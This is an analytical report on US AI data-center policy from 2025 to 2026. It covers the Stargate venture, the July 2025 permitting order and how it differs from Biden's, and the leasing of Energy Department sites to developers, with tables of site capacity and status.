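On January 21, 2025, a week after Biden signed his order on federal sites, President Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a private venture to build data centers for OpenAI. The companies behind it planned to spend $100 billion immediately and up to $500 billion over four years. The federal government committed no money, but Trump promised emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already under construction. In late 2026, Abilene was the only one of Stargate's seven US sites known to be running.

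### The plan and its investors

According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the initial investors were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm based in Abu Dhabi (Fortune, 2025). SoftBank would be responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, would be chairman. Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners.

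The companies justified the project by saying it would secure American leadership in AI, help protect national security and create hundreds of thousands of jobs. They also called it a critical step toward AGI, but did not say when they expected AGI to arrive.

### What the speakers said

Trump talked mainly about investment, jobs and competition. In the official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025), he predicted more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately." He called China a competitor and said the money would normally have gone there or to other countries. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

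Trump's main promise was to make it easy for the companies to build power plants at their data centers. "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations," he said, the day after declaring a national energy emergency. He told a reporter that he would not rescind Biden's order on federal land because he wanted the land opened up for data centers, but he revoked the order six months later.

Son was the most direct about AGI. He told Trump that it was "coming very, very soon" and was not the final goal. He said artificial superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never thought they could solve. He gave no year for either, but said he wanted to complete the spending within Trump's term.

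OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was glad that AGI would "get built here," and in the same sentence mentioned hundreds of thousands of jobs and a new American industry. When Trump then asked him about medical research, Altman predicted that AI would help cure diseases at an unprecedented rate. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, talked almost entirely about medicine. He described AI that could help doctors use health records, detect cancer from a blood test, and design a personal cancer vaccine in about 48 hours.

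Trump promised help with electricity before Son or Altman spoke. He publicly cited competition with China and the benefits of investment, and later linked cheaper energy to lower prices for everything else. These reasons concern the race with China and energy dominance, and none involves an AGI timeline.

### Altman's phone call to Trump

Days before the inauguration, however, Altman told Trump in a private 25-minute phone call that the industry would achieve AGI during his administration, according to three people familiar with the call. Kang and Metz reported in *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump* that Altman presented the $100 billion data-center deal as a way to reach AGI before China.

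If this account is right, Trump heard a forecast of AGI by January 2029 before he promised to help Stargate, but that does not show the forecast changed his decision. Kang and Metz describe the call as an appeal to his love of a big story and a big deal, and his desire for new investment would have been reason enough to support the project even without the forecast.

Altman also had business reasons to want Trump's support. The Information reported that Microsoft was giving OpenAI less server capacity than Altman wanted, and that he faced a lawsuit from Elon Musk, who was close to Trump. Before the election, Altman had argued that AI infrastructure would help decide a contest between democratic and authoritarian countries, according to To Vima's *How Sam Altman Outfoxed Elon Musk to Become Trump’s AI Buddy*. That argument would have suited either party's candidate.

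### What was under way before Trump took office

The Stargate name was at least ten months old when the venture was announced. In March 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion project with a supercomputer called Stargate, due to launch in 2028. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted this report on the day of the announcement but could not tell whether the new venture was an update of that plan. Oracle had also been working with OpenAI since a deal announced seven months before the White House event, according to Fortune (2025).

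The Abilene site was further along. Workers were clearing land by the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and the site had a 200 MW substation from 2022. About five months before the announcement, the developer, Crusoe, applied to Texas for a permit to build a 360 MW gas plant there. The state approved it in six days, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its*. Crusoe started putting up the first two buildings in September 2024 and ordered ten gas turbines in December.

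Ellison told the White House audience that ten buildings were under construction. Cleanview's dates suggest that only two were, since Crusoe started on the third and fourth in March 2025. The finished campus has eight buildings.

Trump therefore had no part in starting the Abilene project, but he may have influenced the $500 billion plan. Son said that the partners had signed their agreement on inauguration day and would not have gone ahead if Trump had lost. Son had promised Trump a $100 billion investment the previous month, and Trump had asked him to make it $200 billion. Son had reason to flatter the president, but investors may also have expected more favorable policies under Trump.

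The event may have helped with fundraising too. The New York Times, quoted by Siegler, reported that OpenAI had been struggling to secure the $100 billion. A president's public support could reassure investors even if he used none of his legal powers. Kang and Metz report that the partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for a deal that had been in progress for months.

### Disputes over money and changes of partner

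Within days, Musk said the partners did not have the money. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI and SoftBank were at odds and that Stargate's near-term goal had shrunk to building one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. The two companies replied that they were still committed to 10 GW, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI, Oracle Expand AI Infrastructure Partnership* (2025).

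The 10 GW target was new to the public. The January announcement had given only a sum of money, but in July OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* described the White House commitment as $500 billion for 10 GW.

That post announced an agreement with Oracle, not SoftBank. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that OpenAI and Oracle were building their "Stargate" sites outside the joint venture. By April 2026 the name had become a brand for all of OpenAI's data-center plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). Progress at these sites is therefore a poor guide to how much of the promised $500 billion the original venture has spent.

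SoftBank stayed involved through its subsidiary SB Energy, which builds data centers and power plants. In January 2026 SoftBank and OpenAI invested $1 billion in SB Energy, and OpenAI leased 1.2 GW of data-center capacity from it (OpenAI, 2026).

In August, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy for a much larger campus in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia agreed to provide credit support for the first 4.25 GW and to buy a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. Nvidia would reportedly cover up to $105 billion if OpenAI dropped the lease and SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Nvidia would therefore bear much of the risk of a project that buys its chips.

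The financing came under strain that fall. In September Oracle said events beyond its control would delay its New Mexico site and asked to postpone lease and loan payments, according to *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026) in the Russian trade publication ServerNews. Hoffman (2026) explained in *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble* that these projects combine loans, insurance and payments tied to construction milestones, so one delay can expose many lenders and insurers to losses. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of Financial Times reporting, says that SB Energy put off its plan to sell shares to the public and that Oracle was keeping its planned opening date in New Mexico.

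### Gigawatts announced and gigawatts running

In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more sites, which brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW (OpenAI, 2025). In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) stated that the company had passed its 10 GW goal, originally set for 2029. Bloomberg reported that the 10 GW referred to signed contracts, not working data centers. OpenAI had added 3 GW of the total in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead of*.

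The planned capacities below, which include cooling, come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey of the seven US sites:

| Site | Planned power | Main power source | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and the grid | All eight buildings probably running by November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Under construction in October 2026 |
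| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Under construction in September 2026, with a warning of power delays |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site | Under construction in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | Foundation work in early 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid | Foundation work in early 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Grid | Some land cleared by early 2026 |

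The first building at Abilene opened around September 2025 and the second in December. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it corrected an estimate of four buildings running in April 2026 because a post by Oracle implied that there were only two. Oracle said in September that six buildings with 618 MW of computing equipment were ready. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened by November, bringing the total to 824 MW, or about 1.2 GW with cooling. It estimates the cost of the campus at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500 billion.

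Abilene's 1.2 GW is about an eighth of the 10 GW that OpenAI had under contract. OpenAI was probably using more than 1.2 GW in total, because it also had contracts with other suppliers, such as Amazon.

The developers built their own gas plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection. The first two buildings at Abilene took 12 months, the fastest that Cleanview had measured, but later ones fell behind. During the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment shut the site down for days at a time. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for typical data-center buildings. The Anthropic-Amazon campus in Indiana, which uses grid power, passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026.

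OpenAI also changed its plans. It decided against expanding Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project. OpenAI paused a project in Britain because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway. In July 2026 it was promoting a 3.2 GW site in Georgia and trying to calm local opposition (Collins 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data*). Three weeks later it had to delay the project (Skibell 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*).

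After the November 2026 midterm elections, in which some supporters of data center restrictions won, OpenAI discussed revising its capacity plans for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). The company also promised to change how it builds data centers, which it now called "compute campuses" (Combs, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*, 2026).

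### Federal help the sites used

Published accounts of Abilene identify no federal land, loan, permit or emergency order that the site used. Texas issued the permit for the site's gas plant while Biden was still president. Crusoe already had that permit and had ordered its first turbines when Trump promised to make on-site power easier.

State decisions also mattered more at the next two sites. In November 2026, after a two-month pause in such approvals, Texas approved a 2.6 GW gas plant with 620 engines for the Shackelford County campus. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the previous permit covered less than half of the power the campus needed. In New Mexico, the state land office blocked a gas pipeline to the site in March 2026. The pipeline also involved a federal permit process at FERC, which environmental groups were trying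 to slow to allow more public comment.

The clearest federal contribution is to the Pike County campus, part of which will stand on Energy Department land. OpenAI has leased about 8 GW of computing capacity there, but it expects only the first 800 MW to be ready in 2028 and construction to continue until 2032 (OpenAI (2026)). If AGI arrives during Trump's term, as Altman forecast, most of the campus will open too late to help build it. OpenAI says it leased the capacity to meet its long-term needs for frontier training and growing demand for its products, both of which could continue well after 2028.

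## The July 2025 permitting order and what it kept from its predecessor

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which revoked and replaced Biden's order on federal sites. The new order kept the offer of federal land and applied most of its permitting shortcuts to large AI data centers anywhere in the country, along with the power plants, pipelines and factories that supply them. It dropped Biden's conditions on clean power, labor and AI models, and it set no date for any data center to open. By December 2026, at least two data-center projects had joined the federal fast-track list, but neither had begun operating.

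### Which projects qualify

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation. It also covers the materials, products and infrastructure that these data centers depend on, such as transmission lines, gas pipelines, turbines and chips. A project of either kind qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

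- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million
- it adds more than 100 MW of load
- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it

Every data center that fits the definition adds more than 100 MW of load, so it qualifies automatically. The $500 million threshold mainly helps suppliers, such as power plants and transformer factories. A 50 MW data center does not fit the definition, even though it would cost about $1.3 billion at the same cost per megawatt as Stargate's Abilene campus.

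Trump's order covers AI and its supply chain in general, and its definition doesn't require a data center to be able to train a leading model. A 100 MW data center that only ran models for users would qualify, whereas Biden's order would have excluded it from the federal sites. The definition of supplies is so broad that even a steel mill could arguably qualify, because data centers are built with steel.

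The order lists several power sources: gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources." A dispatchable plant is one that an operator can turn up on demand. The order does not name wind or solar, but the list is not exhaustive, so a solar farm built for a data center might still qualify.

### The AI Action Plan

The same preference appears in the AI Action Plan, *Winning the AI Race*, which the White House published that day. The Congressional Research Service lists the rapid construction of data centers among the plan's key provisions. The infrastructure section calls for keeping the existing grid stable and giving priority to connecting "reliable, dispatchable power sources," according to *President Trump Targets Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Deployment in Recent Executive Actions* (2025) by ESA, an environmental consultancy. ESA took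 this wording as a sign that the administration favored fossil fuels, geothermal and nuclear power over wind and solar. The American Nuclear Society's *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025) also concluded that nuclear power would play a significant role.

Urgency alone does not explain this preference, which favors other sources over solar panels and batteries even where those would be the fastest choice. The fuel choice fits energy-dominance reasoning better, while the plan's title openly expresses race reasoning.

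### Financial help

The order directs the Commerce Secretary to start an initiative that could offer loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to buy a project's output. It sets no amount or deadline. Biden's order had also directed agencies to check whether their loan programs could help, but only for projects on federal sites.

Federal money can bring a project under NEPA, the environmental review law, if an agency has enough control over how the developer uses the money. Trump told agencies to presume they lack such control when federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost. A $10 billion project could therefore take $4.9 billion in federal loans without the loans triggering a review. It would still need a review if it stood on federal land or required a major federal permit.

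### How a categorical exclusion works

NEPA has three levels of review. An environmental impact statement is a detailed study of a project with significant effects. An environmental assessment is a shorter study to determine whether the effects will be significant. A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip both for a class of actions that it has already decided normally has no significant effect. The agency only has to confirm that a project belongs to the class.

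Trump's order gave agencies ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that could help data centers and told them to create new ones. Scarlett (2026), head of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, explained the procedure to agencies in *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*. To create an exclusion, an agency writes up its evidence, consults the council, usually for 30 days, and publishes a notice. NEPA does not require the agency to ask for public comment. An agency can also borrow from the more than 2,000 exclusions that over 80 agencies have established.

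In June 2026, the Energy Department adopted a categorical exclusion for power lines from the Agriculture Department. It covers lines of any length below 69 kilovolts, up to 25 miles of line below 230 kilovolts, and up to three miles at higher voltages, according to the Department of Energy's *Notice of Adoption of U.S. Department of Agriculture Categorical Exclusions* (2026). The department expects to use the exclusion when it helps pay for a line. A 20-mile line at 138 kilovolts would qualify, but a ten-mile line at 345 kilovolts, which could carry far more power to a large campus, would not. The exclusion therefore doesn't cover the longest high-voltage lines, which take the most time to build.

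The agency must also look for "extraordinary circumstances," unusual conditions that could make a normally harmless project harmful. Under Scarlett's guidance, an agency that finds one can still use the exclusion if it concludes that serious harm is unlikely or if the developer changes the project.

Much of this policy was in place before the July order and had little to do with AI. In 2023, Congress let agencies borrow each other's exclusions. The White House council withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations in April 2025, following an energy order from Trump's first day in office. In May, the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the one under review. Seven agencies published narrower NEPA rules on July 3, according to Compute Law Blog's *Federal environmental review and wetlands for AI data center sites*, a guide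 by a law student. These changes also help highways and mines, and the administration would probably have made its changes without any interest in data centers.

### The fast-track list

The order also uses FAST-41, a program named after part of a 2015 transportation law. Under it, the federal Permitting Council coordinates all the agencies that must approve a project and publishes a single timetable. The program changes how reviews are scheduled but not the environmental standards.

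Under the order, the Permitting Council's director may post a qualifying project on a public dashboard within 30 days of hearing about it from an agency. The sponsor has to request full coverage separately, as the council's *Apply Now* explains. The council reports that covered projects get decisions about 18 months sooner than comparable ones, according to Compute Law Blog. Some of that difference may come from which sponsors apply, since a company with a well-prepared project has more reason to ask for a fixed timetable.

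### Air, water and wildlife rules

Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change regulations under the main air, water and toxic-waste laws where they affected qualifying projects. In December 2025 the agency opened a web page collecting its air-permit guidance for data centers, TechInformed reported. It made a more substantial change in the summer of 2026, when it exempted "islanded" power plants from some acid-rain rules, according to *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026). The exemption can cover a gas plant that serves a data center directly.

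The order gave the Army 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit for building in wetlands and streams. A nationwide permit approves a type of work in advance because its effects are usually minimal. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers added AI data centers to the examples in its existing permit for commercial buildings (Sidley, *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications*, 2026). The new permits run for five years from March 15, 2026 (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, *Announcing Reissuance of the Nationwide Permits (NWPs)*, 2026).

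This was a small change, because data centers already counted as commercial buildings. The Corps kept the existing half-acre limit and rejected a proposal for a separate permit that would have allowed an acre of damage without advance notice. The existing permit remains suspended in Virginia and Maryland, where developers use state-based versions. Google's planned data center at the Port of Little Rock, Arkansas, would fill nearly 17 acres of wetlands, so it needs an individual permit, which can take six months or more to get.

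The order calls for a single endangered species consultation to cover ten years of common construction work at federal sites. No agency had reported completing one by May 2026.

### How much time the shortcuts save

Full environmental impact statements take years, and a quarter took more than six, according to a White House study cited by TechInformed. In the most extreme cases, an exclusion can cut a review from several years to a few weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026).

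Most data centers save far less, because they stand on private land and often need no federal review. Pennsylvania, Texas and Virginia, which had the most proposed data-center capacity in September 2026, have relatively little federal land. Developers had proposed about 87 GW in those three states, according to Berkeley Lab figures cited in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026).

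The shortcuts are more useful for the energy projects that supply a data center. An interstate gas pipeline needs approval from FERC, for example, and a transmission line may cross federal land. But even a developer with every permit may have to wait for a grid connection, which Gibbs reports commonly takes four to seven years in areas with little spare capacity.

The order also can't remove delays caused by local opposition. Liu and colleagues report that in the first half of 2026, such opposition helped block or delay at least 106 data centers, representing about $198 billion in planned investment.

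In December 2026 Trump signed a law that goes further than an executive order could. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act sets tighter deadlines for federal reviews, gives developers more protection from lawsuits, and limits states' power to challenge projects over water quality. Some opponents claimed the bill was really about data centers, while some supporters claimed it would not help data centers at all. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejected both claims. Congress had considered a bill specifically for energy projects that serve "critical artificial intelligence infrastructure," but the law it passed also covers pipelines, power lines and public transit.

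### Projects that used the order by the end of 2026

The first data center to gain FAST-41 coverage was an expansion of the developer QTS's campus near Richmond, Virginia. The Permitting Council (2026) announced the coverage on April 2, more than eight months after the order. QTS already had four buildings running there and wanted permits for two more. It expected to begin construction by January 2028, so the buildings will probably open too late to matter to anyone planning around AGI in 2028.

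The second was SB Energy's 10 GW campus in Pike County, Ohio, which gained coverage in June. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) calls it a "frontier training AI data center." The council had also been preparing to work with a geothermal-powered data center in California, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* (2026).

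Agencies also acted on the order's land provisions. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah* reports that the Energy Department cited the order and two others when it invited proposals for its site at Paducah, Kentucky. The Army chose companies to build at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

There is less evidence that a data center has used a categorical exclusion. In May 2026 the Department of Energy evaluated a lease of about 188 acres at Paducah in its *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026). That form concerns the lease of the land, which is a much smaller step than approving a data center and its power plant.

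None of these cases yet shows how much time the order saved. QTS and SB Energy might have received their permits almost as quickly without it, and a project's place on the fast-track list does not guarantee that the developer will build it.

### The two orders compared

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day in office but left Biden's January 2025 order in force for another six months. The Energy Department used that time to identify 16 possible sites and ask developers what they needed. Section 4 of the July order revoked the January order in one sentence, with no explanation. The table compares the two texts.

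| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Defense and Energy lease sites for frontier AI data centers | Interior and Energy offer sites for qualifying projects. Defense leases land when it considers this necessary or desirable |
| Speed | Permits by the end of 2025 and full operation by the end of 2027, as targets | Deadlines of 10 to 180 days for some agency tasks, but no date for a data center to open |
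| Clean power | New clean power must match electricity use every hour | No requirement. The order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Labor | Wages, apprenticeships and union agreements count in choosing developers | No provision |
| Laboratory security | Leases require physical, cyber and supply-chain protection, including for model weights | No standards for AI developers. Leases on military bases are subject to security considerations |
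| Model evaluation | Developers must agree to work with the AI Safety Institute | No provision |
| Cost to consumers | Developers pay for the infrastructure, and agencies give priority to keeping electricity prices low | No provision |
| Stated purpose | National security, competitiveness, clean energy, and keeping frontier AI in the United States | Technological dominance, national security, prosperity and scientific leadership |

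The orders have more procedures in common than the table shows. Biden's order also asked for new categorical exclusions, use of FAST-41, and a review of nationwide wetlands permits. That review was due on July 13, 2025. Ten days later, Trump revoked Biden's order and gave the Army another 180 days for nearly the same review.

The two presidents also used the same tools differently. Biden wanted agencies to consider public comments before they created exclusions, and he aimed most of the exclusions at federal sites. Trump let agencies create them on "any sufficient basis" and applied them nationwide.

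Consumer protections later returned in other forms. In March 2026, technology companies promised to pay for their own power. The December law requires large data centers to cover infrastructure costs, though the details are unclear.

### Why the policy outlasted the election

One explanation for the continuity is that officials in both administrations believed AI would soon become far more powerful. Biden's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, later said he believed this, and Sam Altman reportedly told Trump the same before the inauguration. Trump's removal of the clean-power and labor conditions fits this explanation, since those conditions could have delayed data centers.

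But Trump also removed the parts of Biden's order most relevant to frontier AI. An official who expected AGI by 2028 would have had good reason to keep the 2027 target, reserve the best sites for frontier training, and protect the finished models from theft. Nothing in the July order suggests that its drafters expected AGI by then but dropped these provisions because they trusted companies to hurry without a target and left security to other measures, though they might have.

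The other explanation is that both administrations were responding to the same industry requests and the same rivalry with China. AI companies asked both for land and faster permits. Biden's order describes competitors "racing to take the lead," and Trump's aims to put the country "further into the lead." The day after Trump's order, the Department of Energy announced its four sites and linked them to lower energy costs and the global AI race. This explanation also accounts for the orders' differences, because each president attached his own energy and labor policies to what the companies wanted.

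This explanation fits the texts better, although the two overlap. A government that responds to companies' requests may be acting on their beliefs about AGI without sharing them. The procedures the two orders share don't help to decide the question, because NEPA exclusions, wetlands permits and federal leases are among the few tools a president has for speeding up construction, whatever the reason.

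The most direct evidence that the two administrations shared a belief about AGI would be internal records, such as a memo tying the 2027 target to an AGI forecast, followed by a similar memo under Trump. A decision to give a scarce federal site to a developer of frontier models when another tenant could have used it sooner or paid more would also support that idea.

A change in one of the possible causes would also help show which of them drove the policy. If companies canceled projects and China fell behind while AGI forecasts stayed the same, officials motivated by those forecasts would keep pushing for construction, while officials motivated by demand and rivalry would probably ease off. If the forecasts slipped to 2040 and the administration carried on as before, it would be hard to argue that they had been the reason for its policy.

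## Leasing Energy Department land to data-center developers

In April 2025 the Energy Department asked data-center developers whether they would build on 16 of its sites. It wanted data centers operating there by the end of 2027. By late 2026 it had announced developers for at least three of the sites, in Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina. The earliest announced opening date among the three is 2028, and the Kentucky campus will not be complete until at least 2031.

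### From 16 sites to four

Before offering any land, the Department of Energy asked companies what they would want. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) called for construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, nearly the same schedule as in Biden's order on federal sites.

The request was otherwise much less restrictive than Biden's order. It covered AI data centers in general, whether or not they could train a leading model, and asked companies what theirs would be used for. It also did not specify clean energy, as Utility Dive pointed out. Developers would get a long-term lease or an easement (a right to use the land), and the department could require them to pay for everything, including grid upgrades.

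The sites varied widely in size. Idaho National Laboratory covers 890 square miles, while the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado offered 11 acres for a 100 MW data center. Several laboratories could not meet OpenAI's minimum of 300 buildable acres. Argonne, near Chicago, offered 110 acres and estimated that it could fit 1 GW on them. Its "early target" for operation was 2028, which was already later than the department's schedule.

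In July 2025 the department chose four sites where it would invite developers: Idaho, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River in South Carolina. It chose them partly for their existing infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Energy announces first 4 AI data center sites on federal lands*. Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio, was on the list of 16 but not among the four, though it later became the largest project.

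| Site | Developer | Planned data center | Planned power supply | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW, mostly on private land next to the site | 10 GW, including 9.2 GW of gas | Not yet under construction in September 2026; first 800 MW due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 GW, including about 1.2 GW of computing | 2 GW of gas and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Partnership announced in July 2026; completion due in 2031 |
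| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | About 2 GW, with gas first and nuclear later | Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |

### Paducah, Savannah River, Idaho and Oak Ridge

The department asked for offers at Paducah in November 2025 and announced the winners eight months later. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and run the campus, and the power company NextEra will build and own the plants that supply it. The companies plan to spend more than $100 billion, all of it private, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Two local electric cooperatives will deliver the power, but Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the agreement.

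The department gives 2031 as the completion date, while *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) gives 2032. Neither gives a date for the first building.

Paducah is part of the department's American Energy Hubs initiative, which aims to turn its former industrial sites into centers of energy production, manufacturing and technology. The department promises that the project will have electricity left over for the regional grid, but that surplus may be small when the grid most needs it. If the campus were drawing its full 1.8 GW, the gas plants would have only 0.2 GW to spare, even with all of them working. The batteries could add much more for a few hours, but they would have to be charged first.

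Savannah River is at an earlier stage. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, ran the competition there. According to its *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026), Amentum won the right to negotiate a lease in phases, not a final award. Any lease will depend on permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals. The agency did not announce an opening date.

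The same announcement mentions the other three sites from July 2025 only as places where the department had decided to invite developers, so it doesn't show whether Idaho or Oak Ridge had a developer by then. Both sites have advantages for a company that eventually wants nuclear power, because the department had already studied land for new reactors at Idaho and Oak Ridge is about five miles from a proposed small reactor. Oak Ridge also had about 100 acres suited to early development, near 500-kilovolt lines. A transmission project near the Idaho site was not due to enter service until October 2028, after the department's target date for data centers.

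### Portsmouth

Portsmouth returned to the department's plans partly through a trade deal. In March 2026 the Energy and Commerce Departments announced that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy would build its 10 GW Pike County campus there. Japan would provide $33.3 billion for gas plants, out of the $550 billion it had promised to invest in the United States, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the partnership "a direct result" of Trump's trade policies, a motive unrelated to AGI.

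In return, SB Energy committed $4.2 billion for transmission lines and substations, money to speed up the cleanup of the old uranium plant, and $40 million for nearby communities, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

The first phase of the campus will occupy 189 acres of the federal site, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). Salley (2026) reports in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* that the registration statement SB Energy filed before its planned share sale lists 17 buildings with about 8 GW of computing capacity, a substantial majority of them outside the department's property.

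SB Energy's request for a place on the federal fast-track list also concerns private land. Its *Portsmouth Data Center* describes a complex on about 2,700 private acres next to the federal site. The company asked for help getting a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers and said it did not need permitting support from the Energy Department.

The old plant's electrical connections may matter more to the project than its land. The site was designed to draw 2.2 GW because enriching uranium took a great deal of electricity. OpenAI, the tenant, expects the first 800 MW to rely largely on the local utility's existing equipment. The campus's 17 buildings average 472 MW each, so 800 MW is enough for fewer than two average buildings. The rest of the campus needs new power plants and transmission lines.

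SoftBank is far from certain to deliver those plants on time. Although Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Lutnick broke ground in March, SB Energy described the project as not yet under construction in a filing about five months later, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). SB Energy was operating about 2.2 GW of solar plants and batteries, but no data centers or gas plants. A different SoftBank affiliate was responsible for the Portsmouth gas plants, which did not yet have financing or signed contracts.

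Nvidia's published schedule assumes these problems can be solved fairly quickly. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, the company expects the roughly 4 GW it is helping to finance to enter service between 2028 and 2030.

### What federal land offers, and what slows it down

A former uranium plant offers land and infrastructure that a developer would otherwise spend years assembling. The Paducah site, for example, was designed for up to 3 GW of power and 30 million gallons of water a day, and it already has roads and railway tracks. The developer can negotiate with one landlord for a large area instead of buying farms one at a time.

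Officials also hoped that leases, which bypass many local land-use rules, would help them overcome local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026).

State and local governments still have some control over these projects. The department's 2025 request left developers responsible for meeting state and local electricity rules, including those for grid connection. The Paducah project therefore needs approval from Kentucky's regulator even though the federal government owns the land.

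In Ohio, SB Energy also wanted a tax agreement with Pike County. The commissioners approved a nonbinding outline on November 18, 2026. Officials had finished it at 1:30 that morning, according to *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026). Under the terms published by Pike County (2026), each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, the company would pay local governments and schools $1.5 billion if it built all 17 buildings. It would owe $120 million of that by September 2029, whether or not any building was running. These terms suggest that the county still had some bargaining power.

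Developing old nuclear sites involves extra delays. The department has been cleaning up Portsmouth since 1989 and releases land for new uses as the work proceeds. Redevelopment at Portsmouth and Paducah also requires input from a local organization set up to find new uses for the property. Savannah River requires safety and security reviews that an ordinary industrial site would not.

So far, developing data centers on federal land has not been faster than on private land. At Abilene, the developer went from clearing land to opening a building in about 16 months. The Energy Department took almost as long to go from requesting information to announcing developers for Paducah and Savannah River. Some of that time went to setting up a new program, so later leases could go faster.

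### Military bases and Interior Department land

Other agencies have offered land, including the Army at Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground. The Interior Department manages much more land than the Energy Department, most of it in the West. News reports in September 2026 described proposals covering at least 17,600 acres in six western states, about five times the area of the whole Paducah site.

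Despite their size, these proposals may be slow to produce anything. Open land in the West seldom has the heavy-duty power lines and water supply of an old uranium plant. A developer on open land avoids the cleanup, but may have to bring in power and water or wait for someone else to do so.

### The 2027 goal and the 2031 campus

The department's original goal was for data centers to begin operating by the end of 2027. The first 800 MW at Portsmouth is due in 2028, up to a year late. The four years between the goal and Paducah's expected completion in 2031 overstate the delay there, because a large campus can open one building at a time, as Abilene did. The department also missed its goal of starting construction by the end of 2025, and did not ask for offers at Paducah until that November.

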